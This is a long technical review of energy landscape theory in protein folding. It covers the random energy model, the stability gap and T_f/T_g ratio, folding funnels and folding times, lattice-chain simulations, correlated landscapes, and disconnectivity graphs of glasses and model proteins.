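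Bryngelson and Wolynes chose a = −0.2T and b = 2.6T as reasonable values. With ν = 10, the two minima are at ρ ≈ 0.15 and ρ ≈ 0.90. The folded minimum is lower by about 0.07T per amino acid, and about 75% of the amino acids change from non-native to native on folding, in line with experiment. For a chain of 100 amino acids the difference is 7T, or about a thousand folded molecules for each unfolded one. The barrier is only about 0.02T per amino acid, or 2T for the whole chain. If the barrier alone slowed folding, it would have to be about 18T for a protein to fold in one second, so with these values most of the delay would have to come from something else, such as trapping in misfolded shapes.

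### Freezing and the four phases

The random non-native energies can also freeze the chain. At a given ρ, the entropy reaches zero at the temperature

T₀ = √{[Δε²(1 − ρ) + ΔL²(1 − ρ²)] / 2s(ρ)}.

This is Derrida's freezing temperature, except that the variance and the entropy depend on how much of the chain is native. Below T₀, each chain in a solution stays in one shape, which differs from chain to chain.

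Depending on the energies and the temperature, the model has four phases:

| Phase | State of the chains |
|---|---|
| Unfolded | Each chain moves among a huge number of mostly non-native shapes |
| Folded | Most amino acids are in their native states |
| Folded frozen | The chains are frozen, and the native structure is favoured |
| Misfolded frozen | The chains are frozen in a few low-energy shapes, and the native structure is not favoured |

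The transition between the unfolded and folded states is first-order, like melting, and in a molecule of finite size it becomes the all-or-none folding of small proteins. Freezing is gradual and releases no latent heat. For their phase diagram, Bryngelson and Wolynes set both ε₀ − ε̄ and Δε to 2.18T and varied the interactions between amino acids. Random energies of that size are large enough that, even with no randomness in the interactions, the formula for T₀ puts the freezing point of the unfolded chain at about 0.92T. The chains in the diagram are therefore never far from freezing.

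The frozen phase was the new prediction, and there was little evidence for it. Bryngelson and Wolynes pointed to the molten globule, a compact but disordered state that α-lactalbumin and cytochrome c form in acid. Heat absorption measurements on α-lactalbumin suggested that this state unfolds more gradually than the native one, as a frozen phase should. They also thought freezing might explain why some proteins, such as elastase, sometimes fail to refold. But the molten globule is not completely frozen, and they acknowledged a rival explanation, that it is simply a collapsed chain, like a polymer made from a single kind of unit.

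### How much lower the native state has to be

Later work reduced the model to three quantities. S₀ is the entropy of the compact shapes. ΔE, the roughness, is the standard deviation of their energies, and δE is the depth of the native state below their average energy. Two temperatures then describe the protein. At the folding temperature T_f, the native state and the misfolded shapes are equally probable. At the glass temperature T_g, the chain would freeze if it had no native state. The relation between them takes a few steps, with energies measured from the average:

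- As in the random energy model, a random chain has a lowest energy of −ΔE√(2S₀) and freezes at T_g = ΔE/√(2S₀).
- In terms of T_g, this lowest energy is −2S₀T_g.
- Above T_g, the misfolded shapes together have free energy −TS₀ − ΔE²/2T, which equals −S₀(T + T_g²/T).
- The native state counts as a single shape, so its free energy is just −δE.
- At T_f the two free energies are equal, which gives δE = S₀(T_f + T_g²/T_f).

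Dividing by S₀T_g gives

T_f/T_g + T_g/T_f = δE/(S₀T_g).

The left side is at least 2, and it equals 2 only when T_f = T_g, where the native energy equals the lowest energy of a random chain. For T_f to exceed T_g, the native state must lie below that energy, and the difference is called the stability gap. Ferreiro and colleagues accordingly define a minimally frustrated chain as one with T_f/T_g above 1.

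As an example, suppose a chain has 60 amino acids with 1.5 compact shapes each. This is far fewer than the 10 or so states of a free amino acid, because most combinations of those states leave the chain extended or make it collide with itself. A model chain of 27 units on a cubic lattice has a similar value. It can fill a 3 × 3 × 3 cube in 103,346 ways, or about 1.53 per unit. For real proteins, Ferreiro and colleagues use an entropy of about 0.6 per amino acid, or 1.8 shapes.

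With 1.5 shapes per residue, S₀ = 60 ln 1.5 = 24.3, so there are about 4 × 10¹⁰ compact shapes. A random chain's lowest energy is 2 × 24.3 T_g = 48.7 T_g below the average. If T_f/T_g is 1.6, the left side of the formula is 1.6 + 0.625 = 2.225, and the native state has to be 54.1 T_g below the average, only 11% further. The gap of 5.5 T_g equals 3.4 T_f, or about 2 kilocalories per mole for a protein that melts at 330 K.

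Random sequences sometimes have such a gap by chance. Plotkin and Wolynes calculate the share of them whose lowest state lies at least a given distance below the next dissimilar one. In terms of T_g their result becomes exp(−gap/T_g). For the chain of 60 it gives:

| T_f/T_g | Depth of native state (T_g) | Stability gap (T_g) | Extra depth over a random chain | Share of random sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
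| 1.2 | 49.5 | 0.8 | 2% | about 1 in 2 |
| 1.6 | 54.1 | 5.5 | 11% | about 1 in 240 |
| 2.0 | 60.8 | 12.2 | 25% | about 1 in 190,000 |

The percentages in the fourth column do not depend on the chain's length, but the gap grows in proportion to length, so the share of sequences with a gap that large falls exponentially as chains get longer. For a chain of length 120 with T_f/T_g = 1.6, the share is about 1 in 57,000.

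The value 1.6 is a rough estimate for real proteins. *Understanding protein folding with energy landscape theory Part I* (Plotkin and Onuchic, 2002) gives a range of 1.4 to 1.9, based on comparing how fast a free chain and a molten globule change shape, since a rougher landscape slows the globule more. For α-lactalbumin, which has a T_f of about 340 K, this puts T_g between 180 and 240 K. At body temperature, about 310 K, a random chain with the same composition would therefore keep moving among a great many shapes without settling in any of them.

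### Testing the assumptions

The assumption of independent energies cannot be exactly true, because two shapes that share most of their contacts have similar energies. It is a good approximation if such pairs are rare. Plotkin and Onuchic (2002), in *Understanding protein folding with energy landscape theory Part II*, expect this for compact chains, where two randomly chosen shapes have few contacts in common. Shakhnovich and Gutin (1989), in *Formation of unique structure in polypeptide chains*, also supported the approximation. They applied the replica method to a model of a chain with random links and found a similar freezing once the links were varied enough.

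Pande, Grosberg and colleagues, in *Is Heteropolymer Freezing Well Described by the Random Energy Model?*, tested the assumption by listing the compact shapes of lattice chains. For chains of 27 and 36 units, the lowest-energy shapes of a sequence resembled one another no more than randomly chosen shapes do, as the random energy model requires. They then considered chains of 64 units and allowed only shapes in which units close together along the chain also lie close together in space, a crude imitation of secondary structure. Across 1,000 sequences built from two kinds of unit, the lowest-energy shapes overlapped far more than chance would produce, so the assumption failed. It can also fail for shapes with no contacts in common. If one kind of unit attracts all the others strongly, a sequence with many such units has low energy in every compact shape. Pande and colleagues found this effect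 in a widely used table of contact energies between amino acids, and concluded that the random energy model is questionable for proteins.

Plotkin and Onuchic find that correlated energies also lower the estimate of T_f/T_g, to between 1.1 and 1.4, because a landscape on which similar shapes have similar energies must be rougher to slow motion by the same amount. The true value probably lies between this estimate and the one that assumes independent energies, since the correlated calculation makes the landscape too smooth and the independent one makes it too rough. Both estimates put T_f above T_g, as the principle requires, but possibly not by much. *Statistical mechanics of a correlated energy landscape model for protein folding funnels* (Plotkin, Wang and Wolynes, 1997) had already added correlations between pairs of shapes to the theory.

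The mean-field assumption that native amino acids are scattered at random is also unrealistic. Folding often begins in one region and spreads, so an amino acid with native neighbours is more likely to be native itself. The model also fixes the number of contacts z, although an extended chain has few of them. Lee, Stell and Wang defend this simplification in *First-Passage Time Distribution and Non-Markovian Diffusion Dynamics of Protein Folding* by arguing that the chain usually collapses much faster than it folds.

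A mean-field theory treats the barriers between misfolded shapes as a consequence of the landscape's overall roughness, but in a large protein they depend on local details of the sequence and can vary widely. Plotkin and Wolynes describe sequences with "buffed" landscapes, which are rough but happen to have low barriers, so the chain escapes its traps quickly even without a large stability gap. They estimate that such sequences are rarer than those with a gap. These sequences would also unfold less sharply when heated and tolerate fewer mutations than natural proteins. A large gap is therefore sufficient for fast, reliable folding but not strictly necessary.

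The randomness of non-native contacts is the hardest assumption to check. Evolution may have selected against particular wrong contacts as well as for the right ones, in which case the energies of a random chain would overstate the competition from other shapes. Pande and colleagues found that when they chose a sequence with low energy in a target shape, other shapes fell in energy too, roughly in proportion to the number of contacts they shared with the target. If the energies were fully independent, only the target's would have fallen. Bryngelson and Wolynes's model includes part of this effect, because its average energy falls as ρ rises.

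### How many random sequences would fold?

Shakhnovich and Gutin (1990), in *Implications of thermodynamics of protein folding for evolution of primary sequences*, asked whether a single dominant fold is a rare property that evolution had to find. They used methods from spin-glass theory to calculate the probability that a random chain has a dominant fold. Below a critical temperature, this probability rises rapidly as the temperature falls, and they concluded that a significant proportion of all possible sequences could have one.

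The gap formula shows why this is plausible at low temperature. A shape outweighs its nearest rival by about 20 to 1 if it is 3T lower in energy. The share of random sequences with a gap that large is exp(−3T/T_g), or about 22% at half the glass temperature and 47% at a quarter of it. A random chain is also slow at those temperatures. Plotkin and Wolynes note that the time it takes to escape its traps grows exponentially with its length, so it may have a dominant fold but not reach it. If T_g is near 200 K, the calculation applies only far below the temperatures at which proteins work.

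Other evidence on the number of foldable sequences is mixed. Bryngelson and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which random and designed sequences usually formed several folded structures rather than a single reliable one. *Freezing and folding behavior in simple off-lattice heteropolymers* contrasts a commonly suggested figure, that about one sequence in 10⁹ freezes into a unique shape, with a lattice study in which 4.75% of chains with 27 units of two kinds had a unique lowest-energy state. The two figures measure different things, because having one lowest-energy state is a much weaker condition than being stable in it at body temperature. In the same paper's simulations, ten random chains that could move freely in space all froze abruptly with latent heat, whereas replica theory predicts a gradual, glassy change. The simulated chains were completely flexible and had no side chains,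 which removes much of the frustration of a real protein.

Natural selection would favour sequences with a gap, however common the others are. Plotkin and Onuchic estimate that a random chain the size of a small protein has between 300 and 10,000 separate groups of low-energy shapes at its glass temperature. If each molecule fell into one of them at random, only about one in a thousand would have the working shape, and the cell would have to destroy the rest. The lowest states of such a chain also have nearly equal energies, so a single mutation could replace the working shape with an entirely different one.

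## The folding funnel and the theory of folding times, 1989 to 1997

The stability gap determines whether a chain will stay in its native state, but not how long the chain takes to get there. Bryngelson and Wolynes extended their model to folding times in 1989. Over the next eight years, they and other researchers compared the calculation with simulations of short model chains and combined it with a picture, the folding funnel.

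### Origins of the funnel

Popular histories often trace the word "funnel" to a 1987 article by the biophysicist Ken Dill. Dill and Chan themselves credit Bryngelson and Wolynes with first exploring how bumpy folding landscapes are, and Leopold, Montal and Onuchic (1992) with first describing in some detail how a funnel's shape depends on the sequence.

Leopold and colleagues calculated how probability flows among the compact shapes of a model chain on a lattice, allowing it to pass only between geometrically similar shapes. One sequence had a single large funnel, a set of shapes that all led to the same native shape. Another had several stable shapes, each with its own routes leading to it. Simulations agreed with the calculation. Bryngelson and colleagues add that the first sequence folded quickly, while the second failed to find its lowest-energy shape in several long runs. That shape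 had few links to other low-energy shapes. A chain cannot pass through itself, so two shapes that look alike may be many moves apart. Bryngelson and colleagues call this obstacle geometrical frustration.

Dill and Chan's drawings made the funnel familiar to biochemists. Dill and Chan contrast it with a pathway, drawn as a gutter running from one unfolded shape to the native state. A gutter would solve Levinthal's search problem for a chain that starts at its upper end. But the unfolded state includes every shape except the native one, and a chain that starts elsewhere would still have to find the gutter. On a funnel, chains take different routes to the native state, like skiers scattered over a mountainside who descend to the same valley. Dill and Chan also separate two meanings of "pathway" that biochemists often confused. One is an exact sequence of shapes, and the other is a reaction scheme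 with a few named states, fitted to measurements that average over all the molecules in a test tube.

By then few researchers still regarded folding as a paradox. Karplus (1997) remarked that researchers had gone from thinking proteins could not possibly find their native states to thinking they obviously could. A drawing of a funnel is compatible with either view because it does not show how long folding takes. Wolynes, Onuchic and Thirumalai (1995) argued that a few statistical quantities should be enough to describe the funnel and the routes down it, and the 1995 synthesis by Bryngelson and colleagues showed how to calculate folding times from such quantities.

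### Free energy on the way to the native state

The calculation sorts shapes by their similarity to the native state, n, which runs from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for the native state. One can measure n as the fraction of amino acids in their native local shapes or as the fraction of native contacts. The shapes at each n have an average energy Ē(n), a roughness ΔE(n) and an entropy S₀(n). A compact chain of N amino acids has about 1.5^(N(1 − n)) shapes with similarity n, so S₀(n) = N(1 − n) ln 1.5 in units where k_B = 1. For the 60-amino-acid chain, the number of shapes falls from 4 × 10¹⁰ at n = 0 to about 190,000 at n = 0.5.

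As in the 1987 model, the energies at each n follow a Gaussian distribution. At temperature T a chain usually has an energy of Ē(n) − ΔE(n)²/T and an entropy of S₀(n) − ΔE(n)²/2T², which give a free energy of

F(n) = Ē(n) − ΔE(n)²/2T − TS₀(n).

Unlike the 1987 version, this formula does not depend on a particular list of interactions. At high temperature the last term dominates and F has a single minimum near n = 0, where the shapes are most numerous. At low temperature the only minimum is near n = 1. At intermediate temperatures, F can have two minima separated by a barrier, which produces the two populations of two-state folding.

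A funnel drawn with energy as height slopes downwards everywhere, but there can still be a free-energy barrier to folding because the funnel narrows, which represents a loss of entropy. As a chain becomes more native, it loses both entropy and energy. If the two losses stay in proportion, they cancel at the folding temperature and the free energy F is flat. If the chain loses most of its entropy before most of its energy, F rises and then falls.

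In a simple example without roughness, the entropy falls in proportion to n and the energy in proportion to n², as it would if an interaction became native only when both partners were in place. Halfway to the native state, the chain has lost half its entropy, but its energy has fallen by only a quarter of its total drop. At the folding temperature this gives a barrier of T_f S₀(0)/4, or about 6T_f for a chain of 60. The true barrier is the small difference between two large quantities, so it depends on exactly how each changes with n.

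### Escaping from traps

The slope of F gives the direction in which a chain tends to drift. Its speed depends on how long it stays in each misfolded shape on the way. At high temperature a trapped chain has a typical energy of Ē − ΔE²/T, and most shapes it could move to have energies near the average, Ē. It therefore has to climb by ΔE²/T, and the escape time is

t = t₀ exp(ΔE²/T²),

where t₀ is the time a large segment of the chain takes to move. In an ordinary chemical reaction the barrier is fixed, so the exponent grows as 1/T. Here the traps also become deeper as the temperature falls, and the exponent grows as 1/T².

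Below twice the glass temperature, a chain escapes faster by waiting for a rare neighbouring shape of unusually low energy than by climbing to an average one. Between T_g and 2T_g the escape time is then

t = t₀ exp[S₀ − ΔE²(1/T_g − 1/T)²].

Bryngelson and colleagues print this formula with a plus sign before the last term. *Diffusive Dynamics of the Reaction Coordinate for Protein Folding Funnels* (Socci, Onuchic and Wolynes, 1996) restates the 1989 result in a form that gives a minus sign. The minus sign must be right. Since ΔE² = 2S₀T_g², it makes both formulas for the escape time give an exponent of S₀/2 at 2T_g. With a plus sign the exponent would be 3S₀/2, and escape would take longer than a complete search of the compact shapes.

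At T_g the time reaches t₀ exp(S₀), and the chain has to search through all its compact shapes, which is a smaller version of Levinthal's problem. For the chain of 60 amino acids, with S₀ = 24.3, the formulas give the following times. The last column assumes that one step takes 10 nanoseconds, which is only a guess.

| T/T_g | Escape time in basic steps | Time at 10 nanoseconds a step |
|---|---|---|
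| 1.0 (full search) | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 6 minutes |
| 1.2 | 1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 minutes |
| 1.6 | 4 × 10⁷ | 0.4 seconds |
| 2.0 | 2 × 10⁵ | 2 milliseconds |
| 3.0 | 200 | 2 microseconds |

A small rise in T_f/T_g thus makes folding much faster. The stability gap that raised this ratio in the 1987 model also lets a chain fold at a temperature where its traps are shallow.

These times depend on an assumption about how chains move. Gutin and colleagues (1998) point out that the random energy model contains no geometry, so Bryngelson and Wolynes had to add rules of motion to it. They used the Metropolis rule, under which a chain always makes a proposed move to lower energy and makes one that raises its energy by E with probability exp(−E/T).

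No known method finds the lowest-energy shape of every sequence in a time that grows only as a power of the chain's length. Bryngelson and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in the same class as finding the shortest round trip through many cities. That result concerns the hardest cases, so either natural proteins settle in a state other than the one with the lowest energy, or evolution has selected sequences for which the search is easy. The proof allows both, but the principle of minimal frustration implies the second.

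### Folding times

To fold, a chain has to cross the free-energy barrier while falling into traps and escaping from them. Bryngelson and colleagues combine the two delays in one formula,

τ = t(n‡) exp{[F(n‡) − F(n_u)]/T},

where n_u is the unfolded minimum and n‡ is the similarity at which the whole expression is largest. This bottleneck need not be at the top of the barrier, since the traps may be deepest somewhere else. It is also a whole band of shapes, whereas the transition state of a reaction between small molecules is usually a single arrangement of atoms.

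If the chain of 60 folds at 1.6 T_g with a barrier of 2T, the barrier multiplies the escape time by 7.4. The total time is then about 3 × 10⁸ steps, or 3 seconds at 10 nanoseconds a step. Trapping can therefore explain the delay that the low barrier of the 1987 model could not.

Taking logarithms of the formula at high temperature gives

ln(τ/t₀) = [F(n‡) − F(n_u)]/T + ΔE(n‡)²/T².

An Arrhenius plot, which shows the logarithm of a reaction time against 1/T, is a straight line for simple reactions. If the barrier and the roughness don't change with temperature, this formula gives a parabola instead. Plots for real proteins do curve, but that is weak evidence for the theory because the attraction between hydrophobic groups also changes with temperature and bends the plot. Simulated chains are a cleaner test because their interactions can be held fixed, and their plots curve too.

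### Folding scenarios and self-averaging

A chain becomes glassy when it has too few shapes left to move among. The number of shapes falls as n rises, so a chain can become glassy partway through folding. If the roughness is the same at every n, the entropy at the chain's usual energy reaches zero at n_g = 1 − (T_g/T)², which is 0.61 at T = 1.6 T_g and 0.31 at T = 1.2 T_g. Bryngelson and colleagues classify folding by the number of minima in F and by where the chain becomes glassy.

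| Type | Minima of F(n) | Where the chain becomes glassy | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0A | One, near the native state | Nowhere | Fast, with a single rate |
| 0B | One, near the native state | Before it reaches the native state | A fast start, then several rates and long-lived intermediates |
| I | Two | Nowhere | A single rate and many routes |
| IIA | Two | Beyond the top of the barrier | Mostly a single rate, with distinct routes late in folding |
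| IIB | Two | Before or at the top of the barrier | Several rates and few routes |

By this estimate, if the barrier lies halfway to the native state, a chain folding at 1.6 T_g is type IIA and one folding at 1.2 T_g is type IIB. The same protein can change type with temperature or acidity.

A property is self-averaging if it is nearly the same for almost every member of a group. Two pieces of brass, for example, have almost the same density even though their copper and zinc atoms are arranged differently. Bryngelson and colleagues suggest that among chains with the same amino acids in different orders as lysozyme, an enzyme that cuts the sugar chains of bacterial walls, the size of the collapsed chain is probably self-averaging. The ability to cut sugar chains is almost certainly not self-averaging, because it depends on the order of the amino acids.

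Above the glass temperature, a chain can reach a fair sample of the shapes at the bottleneck, so its folding rate is close to the average, and a mutation usually changes it no more than a few-fold. Below the glass temperature, the chain can reach only a few of these shapes, and a mutation that alters one of them can change the rate greatly. One version of a protein may then form an intermediate that another does not. In this theory, well-defined pathways are a sign of slow folding, and they should be clearest in chains that can barely fold. Later, experiments that found pathways in proteins that fold well became a main objection to the funnel picture.

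Bryngelson and colleagues tentatively sorted three proteins into these types, warning that the data were insufficient for a firm classification. Chymotrypsin inhibitor 2, which has 83 amino acids, looked like type I. About 77% of its molecules folded with a time constant of 0.02 seconds. The others, which started with the amino acid proline in the wrong one of its two backbone forms, took 43 or 500 seconds. An enzyme that speeds the switch between these forms made them fold faster, so a chain that folds at several rates is not necessarily glassy. Lysozyme looked like type II at high temperature, since after a tenth of a second it had more helix than the native protein and some of that helix had to unfold. Cytochrome c took about 12 milliseconds to collapse and 15 to fold under conditions that kept its iron-containing group from binding to the wrong amino acids. This suggested type 0, with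 little or no barrier after the collapse.

### Six chains on a lattice

Bryngelson and colleagues tested the theory on simulations of chains with 27 units of two kinds, A and B, on a cubic lattice. Two units in contact have energy −3 if they are the same kind and −1 if not. The most compact shapes are cubes with 28 contacts, so no shape has an energy below −84. Chain 002 came from an earlier study, and chains 005, 006, 007 and 013 had random sequences. Chain 004 was chain 005 with one unit changed from B to A.

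| Chain | Lowest energy | T_f | T_g | T_f/T_g | Shortest folding time (millions of steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 004 | −84 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 1.31 | 16 |
| 002 | −84 | 1.285 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 20 |
| 005 | −82 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 23 |
| 006 | −80 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.89 | 52 |
| 007 | −80 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 0.85 | 93 |
| 013 | −76 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 97 |

T_g here is the kinetic glass temperature, at which the folding time has risen to about half the longest run, or roughly 5 × 10⁸ steps. Changing that limit by a factor of eight moved T_g by only about 10%. A separate estimate from the energies of the cubes alone gave 1.17, which is probably an upper bound.

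Frustration affects which low-energy shapes a chain can take. In a chain whose native state has only strong contacts, most shapes just above the lowest energy have 18 to 26 of the 28 native contacts. A frustrated chain with four weak contacts in its native state has shapes almost as low in energy as the native state but with only 4 to 12 native contacts. If the chain falls into one of these shapes, it must undo most of its structure before it can refold.

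The higher a chain's T_f/T_g, the faster it folds, without exception among the six. If the chains were unrelated, the probability of this order arising by chance would be 1 in 720. The evidence is weaker than that, because chains 004 and 005 differ in only one unit and the uncertainty in T_f for the last three chains, about 0.05, is large enough to change their order. The table reliably shows only that the three chains with a ratio above 1 fold faster than the three with a ratio below 1.

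The six chains also aren't enough to establish that T_g matters. It varies only from 0.96 to 1.09, so ranking the chains by T_f alone, or by lowest energy, gives nearly the same order. T_g is derived from the folding times that the ratio T_f/T_g is supposed to explain, so the two temperatures aren't independent measurements. A stricter test would compare chains with equal T_f and different roughness. Because all six chains have the same length, they can't be used to test how folding time grows with chain length, which was the central question in Levinthal's problem.

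The collapse times support the theory better. At moderate and high temperatures, all the chains collapsed to 25 contacts in nearly the same time, although their folding times differed widely. The collapse times also began to differ around and below the glass temperature, T_g. The theory implies this pattern if collapse is self-averaging above T_g and folding depends on the details of the sequence.

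Bryngelson and colleagues then divided folding time by collapse time, to remove the effect of slow motion, and fitted the logarithm of the ratio with a parabola in 1/T. The fit was good, but the coefficient of 1/T² ran from 15 to 24, when it should be half the difference in ΔE² between the collapsed shapes and the bottleneck, or at most 12.5 for these chains. For chain 002, the other two coefficients place the bottleneck at about the energy of the native state, with almost no entropy left. Yet a comparison of all six chains at a temperature of 1.26 suggested an early bottleneck, since only about a tenth of any difference in stability showed up in the folding rate. The theory gives the right shape for the curve, but the bottleneck can't be identified from the fitted coefficients.

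Socci and colleagues ran a more direct test on a chain of 27 units of three kinds, with a folding temperature T_f of 1.509 and a glass temperature T_g near 1. They treated the number of native contacts, Q, as the position of a particle that diffuses over the free-energy curve. The chain spent most of its time in compact, disordered shapes with about 7 native contacts. The barrier lay between 16 and 22 contacts, and after crossing it the chain folded in about 3% of the average folding time.

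To predict the folding time, they measured τ_corr, how long fluctuations in Q last in the disordered state, and used the formula τ = 2πτ_corr exp(ΔF/T), where ΔF is the height of the barrier. The fastest predicted time was well within a factor of two of the simulated one, and the formula also reproduced the slowing at high and low temperatures. This agreement is stronger evidence than the six chains provide, because the predicted time comes from motion in the disordered state rather than from a fit to folding times. An experimenter could in principle do the same with a real protein by measuring fluctuations in its molten globule.

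The temperature dependence of the motion was less decisive evidence. The 1989 formula fitted it with ΔE² of about 15, but the value calculated from the energies was 22 near the glass temperature and 51 at the folding temperature. An Arrhenius law with a fixed barrier of about 7T_f fitted equally well.

### Similar shapes with similar energies

Roughness slows the chain less than the random energy model implies because a chain can leave a trap by loosening one part at a time. The model's error is modest for short chains but grows quickly with length. For a chain of 120 amino acids at 1.6 T_g, its uncorrelated formula gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ steps, or six months at 10 nanoseconds a step.

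Plotkin, Wang and Wolynes included the correlations in the theory in 1997. In a model where the energy is a sum over contacts, two shapes that share a fraction Q of their contacts also share those terms of the energy. If the native state lies δE below the average, then shapes that share a fraction Q of its contacts lie QδE below the average, with a variance of ΔE²(1 − Q²). The free energy becomes

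F(Q) = Ē − QδE − TS₀(Q) − ΔE²(1 − Q²)/2T,

where Ē is now the same for all compact shapes. As Plotkin and colleagues point out, a funnel then requires no separate assumption. One state with exceptionally low energy lowers the energies of all the shapes that resemble it, and a random chain differs only in having no such state.

The formula also shows how delicate the barrier is. When n counts amino acids in their native states, the energy contains a squared term that can produce a barrier. When Q counts native contacts, the energy falls in a straight line. If the entropy also falls in a straight line, then at T_f

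F(Q) − F(0) = −(ΔE²/2T_f)(Q − Q²).

This is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, so the chain would settle halfway to the native state and would not show two-state folding. A barrier appears only if the entropy falls faster at first, which is reasonable for a chain because the first contacts between distant parts close large loops and remove a lot of freedom. With a more realistic entropy for the 27-unit chain, Plotkin and colleagues find an unfolded minimum at Q ≈ 0.1 and a barrier of about T_f at Q ≈ 0.25.

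A higher barrier requires interactions that depend on three or more units at once, such as a side chain fitting into a gap between two others. These contribute little energy until most of the structure is in place. Onuchic, Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes (1997), in *Theory of Protein Folding*, therefore describe the precise origin of the barrier as subtle. The funnel picture explains why a chain can reach its native state quickly, but not, by itself, why small proteins fold in an all-or-none way.

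Wang, Plotkin and Wolynes (1997), in *Configurational Diffusion on a Locally Connected Correlated Energy Landscape*, applied the same correlations to traps. In one of their two models, shapes form a family tree like the valleys of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, and the entropy falls linearly with similarity q to the trap. Even for the deepest trap of a random chain, the slope of the free energy towards the trap is then proportional to

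T/T_g + T_g/T − 2,

which is positive at every temperature above T_g. Each contact that the chain breaks costs energy but frees enough entropy to pay for it, so the chain drifts out of the trap without crossing a barrier. In the random energy model it would have to give up all the energy at once. Their second model drops the family tree, and its traps do have barriers, though lower than those of 1989. Real chains probably have such barriers too, so correlations reduce the delay from trapping without removing it.

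Correlations also change the folding scenarios. With a linear entropy, the glass temperature at similarity Q is T_g√(1 + Q), which never exceeds 1.41 T_g. A chain folding at 1.6 T_g therefore never becomes glassy and belongs to type I, although it was type IIA in the estimate without correlations. A chain folding at 1.3 T_g becomes glassy at Q = 0.69, late in folding.

The scenario for a real protein thus depends on its T_f/T_g. In 1995, Onuchic, Wolynes and colleagues used experimental data on molten globules to estimate the size and roughness of the funnel for small helical proteins, which gave a ratio of about 1.6. Socci and colleagues matched their model chain to such proteins, and its ratio is about 1.5. Plotkin and colleagues treated 2 as typical of proteins.

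Onuchic and colleagues obtained a T_f/T_g ratio of 1.3 from a bulk sample of legumin, a seed protein. The dense sample unfolded at about 410 K, could not refold, and turned glassy at 320 K when cooled. They considered 1.3 an underestimate for single molecules in water, whose glass temperature should be lower. The measurement supports the claim that T_f exceeds T_g, but researchers had hardly begun to study the glass transition in the molten globule, the state to which the theory applies.

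## Landscapes of clusters and glasses, 1982 to 2026

Physicists were already describing ordinary glasses by their energy landscapes when Bryngelson and Wolynes introduced a glass transition for proteins in 1987. A glass is a liquid that has become too slow to flow without forming a crystal. In *The RFOT Theory of Glasses*, Biroli and Bouchaud (2022) give the example of ortho-terphenyl, an organic liquid whose relaxation time, the time its molecules take to rearrange, grows by a factor of 10¹⁰ as the temperature drops by 10%. The frozen arrangement still looks much like that of the liquid. Unlike in a spin glass, every pair of molecules obeys the same forces, so the disorder lies entirely in the molecules' positions.

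### Inherent structures

Frank Stillinger and Thomas Weber gave the standard description of such a landscape in *Hidden structure in liquids* (1982). They took a configuration from a simulated liquid and moved all its atoms downhill in energy until the forces vanished. They called the resulting local minimum an inherent structure. All configurations that lead to the same minimum form its basin, and the basins together cover the landscape. In this description, a cold liquid vibrates within one basin and occasionally jumps to another.

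This division turns the thermodynamics of a liquid into a counting problem like that of the random energy model. Suppose that N atoms have exp(N s_c(e)) minima with energy e per atom, and that the vibrations in every basin contribute the same free energy. A cooling liquid then occupies lower minima, as in that model, and because there are fewer of these, the configurational entropy s_c falls.

The configurational entropy s_c may even reach zero at a temperature above absolute zero. The vibrations of a liquid in one basin have about the same entropy as those of the crystal, so s_c is roughly the entropy of the liquid minus that of the crystal. Castellani and Cavagna, in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, recall that Walter Kauzmann extrapolated this difference to low temperatures in 1948 and found that it would vanish at a finite temperature, now written T_K. In the random energy model,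 s_c does vanish at the glass temperature. A real liquid falls out of equilibrium before it cools to T_K, so T_K can only be extrapolated.

### Drawing a landscape as a tree

A count of minima leaves out the barriers between them. For a small system, researchers can list the minima and the transition states that join them, and draw them as a disconnectivity graph, which Becker and Karplus introduced in 1997 for a peptide of four amino acids. They choose a series of energy levels and, at each level, put minima in the same superbasin if a path between them never rises above that level. Each superbasin becomes a point on the graph, and lines join it to the superbasins it contains at the next level down. Every branch ends at the energy of a minimum. The horizontal positions have no meaning, so the graph can represent a landscape with any number of dimensions.

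Five hypothetical minima, A to E, with energies 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, could form a funnel or a landscape with traps, depending on their transition states. In a funnel, the transition states might be A–B at 3, B–C at 5, C–D at 7 and D–E at 9. In a landscape with traps, they might be B–C at 5, A–D at 7, B–E at 9 and A–B at 11.

| Energy level | Superbasins in the funnel | Superbasins in the landscape with traps |
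|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 3 | AB | A, B |
| 5 | ABC | A, BC |
| 7 | ABCD | AD, BC |
| 9 | ABCDE | AD, BCE |
| 11 | ABCDE | ABCDE |

The funnel's graph has a single stem that runs down to A, with one short branch at each level. A system that starts in E never has to climb by more than 1 to reach A. The graph of the landscape with traps splits into two stems at the top, and a system in B has to climb by 9 to reach A. At a temperature of 1, that climb takes about e⁸, or 3,000, times as long as a climb of 1. The two landscapes have identical lists of minima, so counting minima by energy cannot distinguish them. The graph of a glass splits this way repeatedly, into many stems that end at similar energies.

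In *Energy Landscape of a Model Protein*, Miller and Wales used these graphs to show how frustration affects a chain of 46 beads. Hydrophobic beads attract one another, while hydrophilic and neutral beads only repel. The lowest-energy shape is a barrel of four strands. To map the landscape, they climbed from the lowest known minimum along its softest directions until they reached a transition state, went downhill on both sides to find the minima it joins, and repeated the search from there.

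The graph of the first 500 minima had long branches that split repeatedly, like the graph of a glass. Several barrels had nearly the same energy but were separated by high barriers. Some differed only in how two hydrophobic strands lined up. Sliding one strand along the other would break all the contacts between them at once, so the shortest route between two such barrels usually took more than ten rearrangements.

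Miller and Wales then removed the attraction between every pair of hydrophobic beads that do not touch in the lowest-energy shape. This applies Gō's consistency principle, since only native contacts still attract. The deep traps disappeared, and the graph became a single stem with short branches.

| Property of the 500 minima | All attractions | Native attractions only |
|---|---|---|
| Transition states found | 636 | 805 |
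| Minima with a route to the lowest on which every step ends lower | 67 | 124 |
| Largest number of steps to the lowest minimum | 24 | 15 |
| Average barrier on a step to a lower minimum | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Average barrier on a step to a higher minimum | 2.59 | 3.07 |

The comparison is clean because the chain and its target shape stayed almost the same while the non-native attractions changed. Even without those attractions, the chain was far from a perfect funnel, since three-quarters of the minima still had no route that went down at every step. The graphs cover only low-lying minima and show energy rather than free energy, so they leave out most of the entropy that produces the folding barrier.

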